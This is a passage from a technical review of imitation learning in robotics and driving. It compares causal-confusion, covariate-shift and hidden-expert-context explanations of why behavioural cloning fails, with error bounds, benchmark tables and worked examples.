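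De Haan and colleagues compared the mask search with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an on-policy method that trains a second network to tell the learner's runs from the expert's and rewards the learner when the two are hard to tell apart. GAIL's disadvantage in the experiment was the number of runs it needed, about 1,500 on Hopper to match the mask search. It did equally well with and without the previous action among its inputs, and they conclude that causal confusion is not an issue for GAIL. This counts against the view that the learner needs the right causal model, since GAIL has no causal model.

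The search also did better than history dropout, an earlier method from driving that hides inputs at random during training. The researchers reproduced history dropout by using the same network with nothing hidden at test time. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but much less than the search did, and among the Atari games it helped only on UpNDown.

In the Atari games, the observation is an image, which must be converted into variables before any can be hidden. De Haan and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They trained it as a β-VAE, which encourages each number to represent a separate feature of the image. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Compression reduced the reward somewhat, so the fair comparison is with a network that received the compressed image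 without the symbol for the previous action. Policy execution matched that network on Pong and UpNDown. On Enduro, it did better than the confounded network, which also received the symbol, but worse than the network without it.

To see what the Pong mask had hidden, they replaced the hidden numbers with random values and reconstructed the images. The symbol for the previous action changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were. When they used a random mask that hid as many numbers, the ball and paddles changed a lot, so the effect of the mask found by the search depended on which numbers it hid, not only on how many.

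Querying the expert identified the right causes on MountainCar and Hopper, and it earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But final rewards were lower than with policy execution, and querying the expert didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

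That explanation weakens the causal reading of the results. Of the two modes, asking the expert is closer to the intervention in Proposition 1, which is about what the expert would do. Policy execution only looks for the mask with the highest reward, and it was the only mode that worked on the largest tasks.

De Haan and colleagues also tried starting the search from masks that fit the demonstrations well with few inputs, instead of weighting all masks equally. This sped up the early runs on MountainCar, but it made little difference on Hopper and was hard to train with more variables. Almost all of the improvement came from the interventions.

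### Variables that a mask can separate

A mask can hide the previous action only if some variable contains the previous action and nothing else. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by applying a fixed random rotation to the three inputs, so that each new input mixed position, velocity and previous action. The new inputs contain the same information, but hiding any one removes some information about all three.

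| Search method | Reward with separate inputs | Reward with mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy execution, 30 runs | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries, 20 queries | −140 | −165 |

Mixing the inputs made both methods worse. The researchers call the difference significant, but they give no spread for these averages, so the 8-point gap under policy execution could be partly chance. The 25-point gap under expert queries is more convincing.

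This problem is hardest with camera images and in many of the driving failures described earlier. In the inertia problem, the misleading variable is the car's speed, which the expert also used. If a search over masks keeps the speed, the policy can still be misled by it, and if the search hides the speed, the policy loses information it needs. The same is true of two successive frames, which show both how fast the car ahead is moving and what the driver just did. The method suits inputs like the brake light, which the policy can do without.

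### Setting only the starting state

Both modes of the search need either a reward or an expert who can answer questions, and ordinary demonstrations provide neither. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead intervenes by choosing the state in which each demonstration begins, which is often possible. For example, a person recording demonstrations with a robot arm can usually decide where the arm and the target start.

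The first moment of a run has no history, whereas later every variable depends on the same past, so nearly all of them correlate with each other. If the experimenter draws the starting state at random, nothing earlier can have influenced both that state and the other observed variables.

The method compares each variable observed in the first frame of every demonstration with each part of the starting state, such as the angle of a joint. It keeps an observed variable if some part of the starting state is statistically related to both that variable and the expert's action within the next few steps. Otherwise, it masks the variable, because the variable can't be passing information about the state to the expert. The method checks for these relationships with Hoeffding's test, a standard test for any kind of statistical dependence, using one pair of values from each demonstration.

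Pfrommer and colleagues rely on four assumptions. The causal graph must be the same at every time step, because otherwise findings from the first frame would not apply to later ones. The expert must respond only to observations that reflect the underlying state of the system, and must react within a fixed number of steps. Finally, the probabilities must satisfy a technical smoothness condition.

With unlimited demonstrations, the method provably never hides a variable that the expert used. There are also proofs that setting the starting state keeps every correct mask that natural starting states would have given, and that for some systems it hides nuisance variables that would otherwise stay in.

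They tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. The policy received images that showed the previous action, as the colour of a square in the corner for the cart and as the position of a red dot for the arm. A β-VAE turned each image into a list of numbers, three for the cart and twelve for the arm. With 1,000 demonstrations of the cart task, the method masked only the number that represented the square's colour.

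Over five training runs, the masked policies did much better than plain behavioural cloning on both tasks. They did almost as well as a policy whose designers had covered the corner with a white patch, though a gap remained for the arm. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the gap to numbers that still mixed several features of the image.

The first frame has no previous action, so the researchers gave the square a random colour. This made the task easier because it guaranteed that the colour was unrelated to the starting state. A real brake light may be related to the starting state, since a car that starts on a slope probably has its brake on. The method also needs a record of the true starting state, including quantities such as the pole's angle, which is easy to get from a simulator but harder to get in a real setting such as a kitchen.

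### Attempts on larger robots

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies de Haan and colleagues' search to a simulated two-armed robot that has to pick up a red cube with one arm and hand it to the other. The policy is the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a common design for such robots that predicts an action chunk, here the next 100 actions, in one step. In every demonstration, six other cubes lay on the table, with the same positions and colours each time. The researchers removed these cubes for the test.

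Plain ACT completed the transfer in 89% of attempts with the extra cubes present and in 23% without them. The version with a mask search completed it in 96% of attempts with the cubes and 82% without them. (The paper's text gives 88% instead of 82%, but its table lists 88% as the rate at which the arm touched the cube.) Each figure averages three training runs with 50 attempts each.

The mask in this case covers 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 image features, and the search used 50 runs. Fifty scores can't determine 153,600 weights, so the search can't have identified the causes one by one as it did on MountainCar. In further tests, a random mask with no search gave a success rate of 48%, so training with random masks accounts for 25 of the 59 points gained, and the search for the other 34. With all features visible, the success rate was 2%, probably because the network had been trained with about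 half of its features hidden.

Chen and colleagues also dispute that the method needs separate variables. They prove that once the true causes of the action are known, the function from those causes to the action is uniquely determined, even if the observed variables influence each other. This does not solve the problem in the rotated MountainCar. The proof assumes a correct set of features, but if every feature mixes the red cube with the other cubes, no set contains only the red one.

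This was also probably not causal confusion in the original sense, because a cube that never moves carries no information about what the expert will do next. The failure may instead have come from the table looking unfamiliar.

Another solution was to vary the number, positions and colours of the extra cubes in the demonstrations. The success rate ranged from 34%, when there were always six extra cubes, to 91%, when any number from one to six was equally likely. The best of these beat the mask search, but it required new demonstrations and a good guess about what would change.

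Vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot actions, are larger still, and researchers have intervened on them mainly for diagnosis. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random patches of the camera images and measure how far the predicted action moves. They average over many random patterns to score each region's influence on the action, then calculate how much of the most influential area lies on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections or other objects.

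In the experiments, policies with a larger share of irrelevant areas generalised less well. However, someone has to mark those areas beforehand, so the method measures whether a policy uses the right causes but does not identify them or change the policy.

*CofactVLA* (2026) changes the robot's behaviour at run time. It computes one action from the images and the instruction and another from the images alone, then uses the second to remove from the first whatever the images would have produced anyway. Here too, the designers decided in advance that the instruction is the neglected cause.

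In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) give the learner the causal diagram instead of searching for it. Their tasks run longer than those of de Haan and colleagues and have simulated ant and humanoid robots navigate mazes. The learner receives a compass reading that correlated with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, partly because the same wind affected both, but the wind is different in the test. The diagram shows that the compass doesn't cause anything that matters, so the learner ignores it. The expert also knew things the learner can't observe, which a later account covers.

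Imitation methods that used the compass had a success rate close to zero. Behavioural cloning without the compass reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate for the ant in a medium-sized maze. The difference strongly supports de Haan and colleagues' claim that the choice of inputs can decide whether a policy works at all.

In a larger maze, however, behavioural cloning with the same correct inputs fell to 71.2% of the expert's success rate, and with the humanoid body to 30.8%. Successful runs took about 300 steps in the smaller maze, about 700 in the larger one and more than 1,000 with the humanoid. Tagor and colleagues found that the ant followed the expert's path at first and then drifted into places the demonstrations did not cover. Their methods, which also let the learner practise in the maze, averaged 90% of the expert's success rate.

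## The view that the cause is covariate shift driven by feedback

The ant that drifted off the expert's path in the larger maze was already using the right inputs, so relying on the wrong ones can't be the only reason cloned policies fail. Spencer and colleagues go further and argue that the copycat problem is ordinary covariate shift, made worse because a policy's actions change what it sees next, rather than a problem of causal inference.

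### Feedback between actions and inputs

In their example, a copycat policy drives a car towards a yellow light. Sooner or later the policy brakes by mistake. That braking becomes the previous action in the next input, so the policy brakes again, and it has never learned how to recover.

A past action can affect a policy's next input by changing the world, as when braking slows the car. Designers may also feed the previous action to the policy directly, and Spencer and colleagues note that policies often need it to control a machine smoothly. Leaving it out can therefore make control less smooth, and actions would still affect later inputs by changing the world.

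On this account, the timing of a policy's errors matters as well as their number. A policy that copies its previous action makes few errors, but it makes them when the expert changes action, and feedback then carries each error into later steps.

### Observed and hidden confounders

De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the recordings contain both, so nothing is hidden. They use a standard definition from a textbook by Judea Pearl and colleagues, under which a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ are free of confounding exactly when

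$$P(a_t \mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Seeing a state in a recording must predict the same action as putting the expert into that state. This holds when the state includes everything the expert responds to. For example, a driver with a pedestrian ten metres ahead reacts the same way whether the pedestrian walked out by chance or an experimenter arranged it.

Part of the disagreement comes from applying the formula to different things. Its two sides differ for the brake light alone, as de Haan and colleagues hold, but are equal for the whole observation, which includes the light, the road and the pedestrian. A cloned policy receives the whole observation, so it can in principle learn the effect of each part by comparing moments when the light differs but the road doesn't.

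Behavioural cloning is consistent, which means that it converges on the expert's policy as the number of recordings grows without limit. This holds only if the network can represent that policy and the recordings have full support, meaning that every relevant situation sometimes occurs in them.

Spencer and colleagues conclude that if cloning fails even though the learner can observe everything, there is too little data or the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights would reproduce the expert's behaviour everywhere. The results of de Haan and colleagues are compatible with this, since some of their networks that received the previous action caught up when given more demonstrations.

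### How errors grow with the length of a run

The mathematics of covariate shift goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that the worst-case cost of cloning grows with the square of the length of the run. Let $T$ be the number of steps and let each step cost between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run with policy $\pi$, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert. As Ross and colleagues restate the result, a policy with error $\epsilon$ *on the states that the expert visits* satisfies

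$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Spencer and colleagues state this theorem with the error measured on the learner's own states. That appears to be a mistake, because a much stronger bound holds for errors on those states. The stronger bound depends on $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, $u$ is 1.

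| What the 1% error describes | Bound on the extra cost | Value for $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.01$, $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's states (cloning) | $T^2\epsilon$ | 100 |
| The learner's own states (DAgger) | $uT\epsilon$ | 1 |
| The expert's states, with the learner visiting no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert | $TCu\epsilon$ | 5, if $C=5$ |

The bound on the expected number of bad steps grows with the square of the run's length because a policy can leave the expert's path at any step and, in the worst case, get every later step wrong. For a run of 100 steps with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because the run has only 100 steps. If each mistake ruins all the remaining steps, the expected number of bad steps is about 37.

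Ross and colleagues cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but must then continue from its own predictions. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 1 if the program always received the correct previous item. A copycat policy has much the same problem, because it learns to predict the expert's next action from the expert's previous actions but must then rely on its own.

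The bound for DAgger assumes an error of 1%, which may be harder to achieve on the states that a half-trained policy reaches than on the expert's path. The theorem also adds a small constant and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The bound grows with $u$, which can be large. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ may be as high as $T$, and the bound is 100 again. If the expert needs up to five steps to recover from a mistake, the bound is 5.

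In the last row of the table, $C$ is the largest density ratio, which is how often the learner visits a state divided by how often the expert does. If the learner visits no state more than five times as often as the expert, a 1% error on the expert's states can become at most a 5% error on the learner's, or 5 mistakes in 100 steps. If the learner reaches a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains.

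### Easy, Goldilocks and hard problems

Based on these bounds, Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, which they illustrate with a drone learning to fly through a forest.

In the easy regime, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, so training can reduce the error to zero. The right approach is to collect plenty of data and use a sufficiently flexible network.

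In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert's policy, perhaps because it observes less than the expert does, and it reaches states the expert never visited. The demonstrations contain no examples of how to recover from those states, so Spencer and colleagues think the learner needs an expert it can query during training, as in DAgger.

The Goldilocks regime lies between these. The learner can't copy the expert perfectly, but the expert occasionally visits every state, so $C$ is finite and the recordings contain some examples of recovery. Plain cloning is still limited by the factor $C$. The paper speculates that many practical problems fall in this regime but does not measure how many.

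### ALICE

For the Goldilocks regime they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a family of methods that use the recorded demonstrations and a simulator, without querying the expert again. The simplest version first runs a cloned policy in the simulator to see which states it reaches. It then estimates the density ratio for each recorded state and retrains the policy, giving more weight to errors on states that the learner visits more often than the expert did. The new policy reaches different states, so the procedure repeats, adding each round's weighted data to the data from earlier rounds.

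The brake-light rule from the first section, which is wrong in 20 of 1,000 frames, illustrates the effect of the weights. In ten of those 20 frames, the driver has just begun to brake and the light is still off. If the policy spends 20% of its time in the simulator with an obstacle ahead and the light off, each of these ten frames gets a weight of 20, because together they make up 1% of the recording. The ten frames after braking ends get a weight of zero, because the light never comes on under a policy that never brakes. The rule's weighted error is then 20% instead of 2%, so training is much more likely to abandon it.

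If the density ratios are off by $\gamma$ on average, the extra cost is at most $Tu(\epsilon + \gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the weighted error. With perfect ratios and a weighted error of 1%, the bound is 1 mistake in 100 steps, the same as DAgger's. In practice the estimated ratios can be unreasonably large, so Spencer and colleagues suggest damping them.

Other versions of ALICE compare the states that follow the learner's and the expert's actions, rather than the actions. They assume that the learner can return to the expert's usual states in a single step, which Spencer and colleagues acknowledge is often a very strong assumption. In their example of a task where recovery takes several steps, ALICE can do as badly as cloning, while DAgger keeps a linear bound.

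### Plain cloning on standard benchmarks

Spencer and colleagues then tested cloning on the usual simulated control tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task from experts trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested a version that received the previous action as an extra input.

| Task | Expert's reward | Cloning | Cloning with the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
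| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

In experiments by Spencer and colleagues, plain cloning came close to the expert on nearly every task. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues and others had found that cloning performed poorly. With stronger optimisation and different networks, they obtained reasonable results, which they take as evidence that the original models were misspecified. They conclude that the standard tasks belong to the easy regime and can't reproduce the compounding errors that engineers see on real machines.

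The last column bears on causal confusion, and its results are less clear. The previous action did no harm on MountainCar, one of the tasks that de Haan and colleagues used. On Walker2d and Ant, the reward fell when the policy received the previous action, although the spreads are wide (1,491 and 1,968 in the last column). There is no such result for Hopper or the Atari games, the other tasks in the original study. De Haan and colleagues also found that the harm depends on the number of demonstrations, which a test with 25 demonstrations can't check.

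Spencer and colleagues report no scores for ALICE because behavioral cloning left almost no room for improvement, so the case for ALICE rests on their theorems. They ask for benchmarks that DAgger can solve and cloning can't, with carefully trained versions of both as the upper and lower baselines.

All the tasks in the table are fully observed. When Wen and colleagues hid velocities and forces from the clones, the clones earned far less reward than the expert on most tasks. Spencer and colleagues ran no such experiments, but they point out that one of Wen and colleagues' variants, in effect cloning with a better-designed network, earned about as much as DAgger on many of those tasks.

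### The brake-light car again

We can use the example of the brake-light car to test how far the claim about consistency holds. Suppose first that the camera records each frame just after the driver's foot has moved, so the light is on in every frame with braking and off in every other frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" then fits the recordings perfectly, but so does the rule the driver actually follows, and no amount of extra driving data would distinguish the two.

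ALICE couldn't separate the obstacle from the light either, because there are no frames with an obstacle and an unlit light to give more weight to. The bounds don't apply to this car because they assume the policy sees its input before it acts, and here the recorded input already contains an effect of the action. To separate the two, someone has to cover the light or intervene on it, as de Haan and colleagues recommend.

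Now suppose the light lags by one frame, as in the example with 1,000 frames. The recordings then contain some frames with an obstacle but no light, and longer recordings contain more. A flexible enough network would eventually learn to brake for the obstacle, as Spencer and colleagues expect.

The recordings show an obstacle with the brake light off only at the distance where the driver normally starts braking. A policy that doesn't brake at that point may end up five metres from a pedestrian with the light still off, a state that a careful driver never enters. The density ratio is infinite there, and more recordings of the same careful driver wouldn't help.

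### Where the two views make different predictions

On fully observed tasks with varied demonstrations, the two views mostly predict the same results. Under both, a policy should improve when it gets more data or when its designers hide the previous action from it. De Haan and colleagues think hiding the action removes a false cause, while Spencer and colleagues think it weakens a feedback loop. The success of the mask search on MountainCar therefore supports both views.

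The covariate-shift view explains why GAIL, which trains on the learner's own states, did equally well with and without the previous action, and why the ant drifted despite having the right inputs. But training in the environment did not always work. In the mazes of Tagor and colleagues, a version of GAIL with the right inputs had a success rate relative to the expert of 84.6% in the medium maze. This fell to 13.1% in the larger maze and 0% with the humanoid body, because the learner seldom got far enough through the maze to learn the later part.

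Feedback doesn't explain why methods that used the compass failed in those mazes, because the policy's actions don't affect the wind that made the compass misleading. The learner also couldn't observe the wind, and Spencer and colleagues concede to de Haan and colleagues that cloning can do badly even with unlimited data if a hidden variable influences both the state and the expert's action.

Proponents of this view would still measure the shift and correct for it, partly because they want a method that doesn't need to query the expert. But reweighting the recorded states only helps if the expert's recorded response to each input is still the right one. If a hidden variable affected that response, a policy trained on the reweighted data can still learn the wrong action.

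Spencer and colleagues may be right that "confounder" is the wrong word when the learner observes everything, but a learner with limited recordings still has to choose between rules that fit the data almost equally well.

### Newer theory on compounding errors

Later work has shown that the quadratic bound is not inherent in cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure error per run instead of per step, as the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once. If this happens in 1% of 100-step runs and each step is worth at most one point, the expected loss is at most one point. A 1% error rate per step is a much weaker guarantee, because the policy could depart from the expert once in every run.

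The error per run is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first departure, so covariate shift adds nothing to it. Foster and colleagues prove that maximising the log-likelihood of the expert's actions reduces this error in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, however long the runs are. The result requires a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains the expert's policy, and one network shared across all time steps.

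Under these conditions, querying the expert during training does not, in general, improve on cloning. But if the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the run's length. In experiments on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, which is consistent with the theory.

Measuring error per run also makes a copycat policy easy to spot. The policy that waits at the red light is right on 98 of 99 steps, but it makes a mistake in every recording, so its error per run is 100%. At least for tasks with a few discrete actions, we could therefore detect the copying from held-out recordings, without a test drive. With continuous actions, no policy matches the expert exactly, so we would have to count only deviations beyond some tolerance as mistakes.

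Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of misspecified models to others. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies that case. It arises when, for instance, a human driver can read hand signals at an intersection and the car can't. The learner must then make some mistakes, and it has to interact with the environment to find out which are serious.

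The learner doesn't necessarily have to query the expert, though. One method learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's runs from the learner's, then lets the learner practise from states the expert visited. This provably avoids quadratic growth in error under a condition on the policy class, which weakens the claim that the hard regime always needs an expert available to query. However, practice from the expert's states can be wasted if the learner can't reach them, as with a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there.

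Spencer and colleagues warn that hiding part of the state can make a task too hard even for DAgger, in which the expert answers every query. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found support for this in *To Distill or Decide?*, where they trained simulated walking robots that saw only the last three camera images to imitate experts that saw the full state. As they added more random noise to the motors, DAgger did worse relative to reinforcement learning directly from images.

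For continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint torques, errors can grow faster than quadratically with the length of the run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the growth can be exponential, however easy the training problem is. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that some dependence on length may be unavoidable, because a policy that fits the expert's runs well is only known to match the expert close to those runs.

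*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the possible growth in error over $H$ steps at $2^H$, or $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for a policy that predicts chunks of $k$ actions. For 100 steps, this is about $10^{30}$ without chunks and about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ with chunks of ten. Neither number is a realistic forecast, but the reduction is large. A policy that chooses each action from an older state gets exactly the same reduction, presumably because its latest errors take longer to come back as inputs.

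Experiments with robot policies suggest that compounding errors only partly explain why it helps to execute several actions before looking again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tried to reduce these errors with more data and with noise during data collection. Compounding errors played a large role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. The number of actions the policy should execute at a time depended more on whether the expert had acted on the current state alone or also on what had happened earlier.

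## The view that the expert knew something the learner cannot see

Ortega et al. and Swamy et al. base their account on the exception that Spencer et al. allow, in which a hidden variable influenced the expert. A human driver hears sirens and feels how well the tyres grip, while the policy may receive only a camera image. Both groups argue that a policy copies its own past actions because it treats them as though the expert had chosen them, and so wrongly takes them as evidence of what the expert knew.

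Suppose drivers pull over when they hear an ambulance behind them, and the policy has no microphone. In the recordings, a car that starts to pull over for no visible reason usually has an ambulance behind it, so the best prediction is that it will keep pulling over. If the policy drifts towards the kerb by mistake, its history looks like that of a driver who heard a siren, so the policy pulls over too.

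### The prize and the frog

In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. Someone then builds a model from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

In the recordings, every opened box contains the prize. The model therefore correctly predicts a prize with certainty once it has seen the expert's choice. When the model chooses for itself, it picks each box half the time, because the expert did. It still predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the true probability is now one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

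Let $A$ be the opened box and $O$ its contents. $P(O = \text{prize} \mid A = a)$ is 1 because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is, but $P(O = \text{prize} \mid do(A = a))$ is ½ because a choice made without that knowledge gives no information about the prize's location. More recordings would not help, because the model already has the right probabilities for the recordings.

According to Ortega and colleagues, language models can make the same mistake. A chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu may then treat its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

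### One factor in the posterior

Swamy and colleagues analyze this for longer tasks. Each run starts with a randomly chosen context $c$, such as a target speed, which stays the same until the run ends. The expert sees $c$, but the learner sees only the history $h_t = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$ of states and actions and has to infer $c$ from it.

If the expert chose the actions, the probability of a context together with a history is

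$$p(c)\,p(s_1)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)\;\mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

Here $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of the next state. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each context given the history is proportional to this product. The factor $p(s_1)$ is the same for every context, so it cancels:

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)\;\mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

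If the learner chose the actions, its own policy $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$ takes the place of $\pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)$. The learner can't see $c$, so this factor is also the same for every context and cancels too:

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

The two posteriors differ only in the factor $\pi^E$. The on-policy posterior includes evidence from what happened after each action, but not from the choice of action itself. The off-policy posterior is correct for predicting a recorded expert. A network trained to predict the expert's next action from the history approximates the off-policy result without computing a posterior, and continues to do so after it takes over from the expert.

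### A bandit with five arms

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines, or arms. Swamy and colleagues use a version from Ortega and colleagues in which one arm is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which arm is correct but sometimes pulls another. After each pull, the player gets positive or negative feedback, which is sometimes wrong.

Suppose there are five arms and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time. The expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.9 and each of the other four with probability 0.025. A learner starts with no information, pulls a wrong arm and gets negative feedback.

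The off-policy posterior is computed as if the expert had made the pull. An expert is 0.9 / 0.025 = 36 times as likely to pull an arm if it is correct than if it isn't. Negative feedback has probability 0.4 if the arm is correct and 0.6 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds by two thirds. The odds that this arm is correct, against any other arm, therefore rise from 1 to 36 × ⅔ = 24. The on-policy posterior uses only the feedback, so the odds fall from 1 to two thirds.

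| After one wrong pull and negative feedback | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for this arm against any one other arm | 24 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Probability that this arm is correct | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Probability of pulling it again | 77.5% | 15% |

The last row assumes that the learner acts as the expert would, averaged over the possible contexts. If the learner pulls the same wrong arm a second time and gets negative feedback, the off-policy odds rise to 576 to 1. No feedback can reverse this, because even the worst result multiplies the odds by 24.

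Ortega and colleagues show three short runs of each method, using slightly different numbers. With those numbers, a learner that counts its own actions as evidence doubles the odds for a wrong arm after pulling it, even when the pull gives no reward. Two of the three learners that counted their actions settled on a wrong arm within 20 pulls. All three that didn't were pulling mostly the best arm by the end.

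Swamy and colleagues ran their bandit for 2,000 pulls with many combinations of expert error and feedback error. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every case except when the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner succeeded in some cases and failed completely in others, and a small change in either error rate could switch the outcome. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it chose the right arm in about one run in five.

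The change is so abrupt partly because the odds multiply with every pull, so over 2,000 pulls a small average tendency either way ends in near-certainty. Off-policy, each pull of a wrong arm counts 36 to 1 in its favour. As long as the feedback is right more often than not, the odds for that arm shrink over time only if negative feedback counts against it by more than 36 to 1. This requires the feedback to be wrong less than once in 37 pulls, or 2.7% of the time. With an expert who errs half the time, a pull counts only 4 to 1 in the arm's favour, and the limit rises to 20%.

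Swamy and colleagues also found that the off-policy learner tolerated noisier feedback when the expert was less accurate. They link this to the density ratio, since such an expert makes more of the mistakes that the learner will make.

Both learners in this experiment are Bayes' rule calculations that are given the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback. The experiment therefore shows that the wrong posterior is enough to cause latching, but not that neural networks latch for this reason.

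### Training with the learner's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method they call counterfactual teaching. At each step, the learner predicts the expert's action and takes an action drawn from that prediction. The expert, who knows the context, reveals what they would have done. Training penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability, and the run continues from the learner's action, not the expert's.

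The histories in training then contain only the learner's own actions, which depend on the hidden context only through what the learner has observed. A sufficiently flexible network therefore learns, in effect, to draw a possible context from the on-policy posterior and do what the expert would do in that context, a strategy known as Thompson sampling. Under broad conditions, this converges to the expert's policy.

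Counterfactual teaching closely resembles DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues justify it differently. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert's actions. But they argue that when the expert acts on context the learner cannot see, cloning stays biased no matter how flexible the network or how large the dataset.

Ortega and colleagues describe training from recordings alone as an open problem. If the learner's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have happened. Another recording that starts with the learner's action may come from a run with a different context. Even a dataset of every possible sequence would have this problem, so the learner needs some further assumption about what the expert knew.

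### What the theory guarantees for long runs

Swamy and colleagues compare the average reward per step of the expert and the learner. A policy is asymptotically value-equivalent to the expert if the difference shrinks to zero as runs get longer. The learner can make early mistakes while it works out the context, as long as it recovers.

For DAgger and similar methods, the long-run gap is at most the learner's eventual error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. For methods that compare the learner's runs with the expert's, such as GAIL, it is at most the eventual error. For cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors at every step. If a learner has an error of 10% for the first 50 steps and none afterwards, the first two bounds go to zero, but the cloning bound stays at 5, which guarantees nothing if each step is worth at most one point.

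The on-policy learner matches the expert in the long run if the history eventually reveals enough about the context and some policy available to the learner can use that information. The bandit meets both conditions, provided that the learner keeps trying every arm occasionally.

Swamy and colleagues show that cloning can do this badly using a walk along a cliff, where a learner that falls earns nothing for the rest of the run. At step $t$, the learner steps off with probability $1/(t+1)$. Its error goes to zero, but it has only a 1% chance of still being on the path after 99 steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, it survives six or seven on average.

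The published proof adds these chances as though the learner could fall more than once, so the calculated loss grows without limit. The correct calculation still leaves the learner with almost no reward. The cliff example has no hidden context, so it is about irreversible mistakes. In the bandit, every mistake is reversible, and cloning fails only because of how the learner interprets its mistakes.

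### Hidden speed targets

Swamy and colleagues then tested neural networks on two simulated walking bodies, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each run had a randomly chosen target speed, which the expert could see. In HalfCheetah, the learner was told only whether it was above or below the target. In Ant, it was told the target after 200 steps. The researchers trained each method both with the current state alone and with a history of the last five states and the four actions between them.

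Adding history lowered the reward of the cloned policies on both tasks. With DAgger, adding history caused no sharp decline, and the policy with history eventually predicted the expert's actions on its own runs better than the policy without it.

These results fit the theory, but DAgger also had much more data. In HalfCheetah, cloning used 25 expert runs, while DAgger used the same 25 plus 180 of its own runs labeled by the expert. The comparison can't show how much of DAgger's advantage came from avoiding false evidence rather than seeing more situations.

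The clones in Wen and colleagues' experiments mostly benefited from history, which let them estimate the missing velocities. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little when the observations largely reveal what the expert knew, and this may explain the difference. But Wen and colleagues' clones still copied their own past actions more than the expert did, and the driver at the red light responds to something the policy can also see, so hidden context doesn't explain these cases well.

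### Deciding from a causal graph

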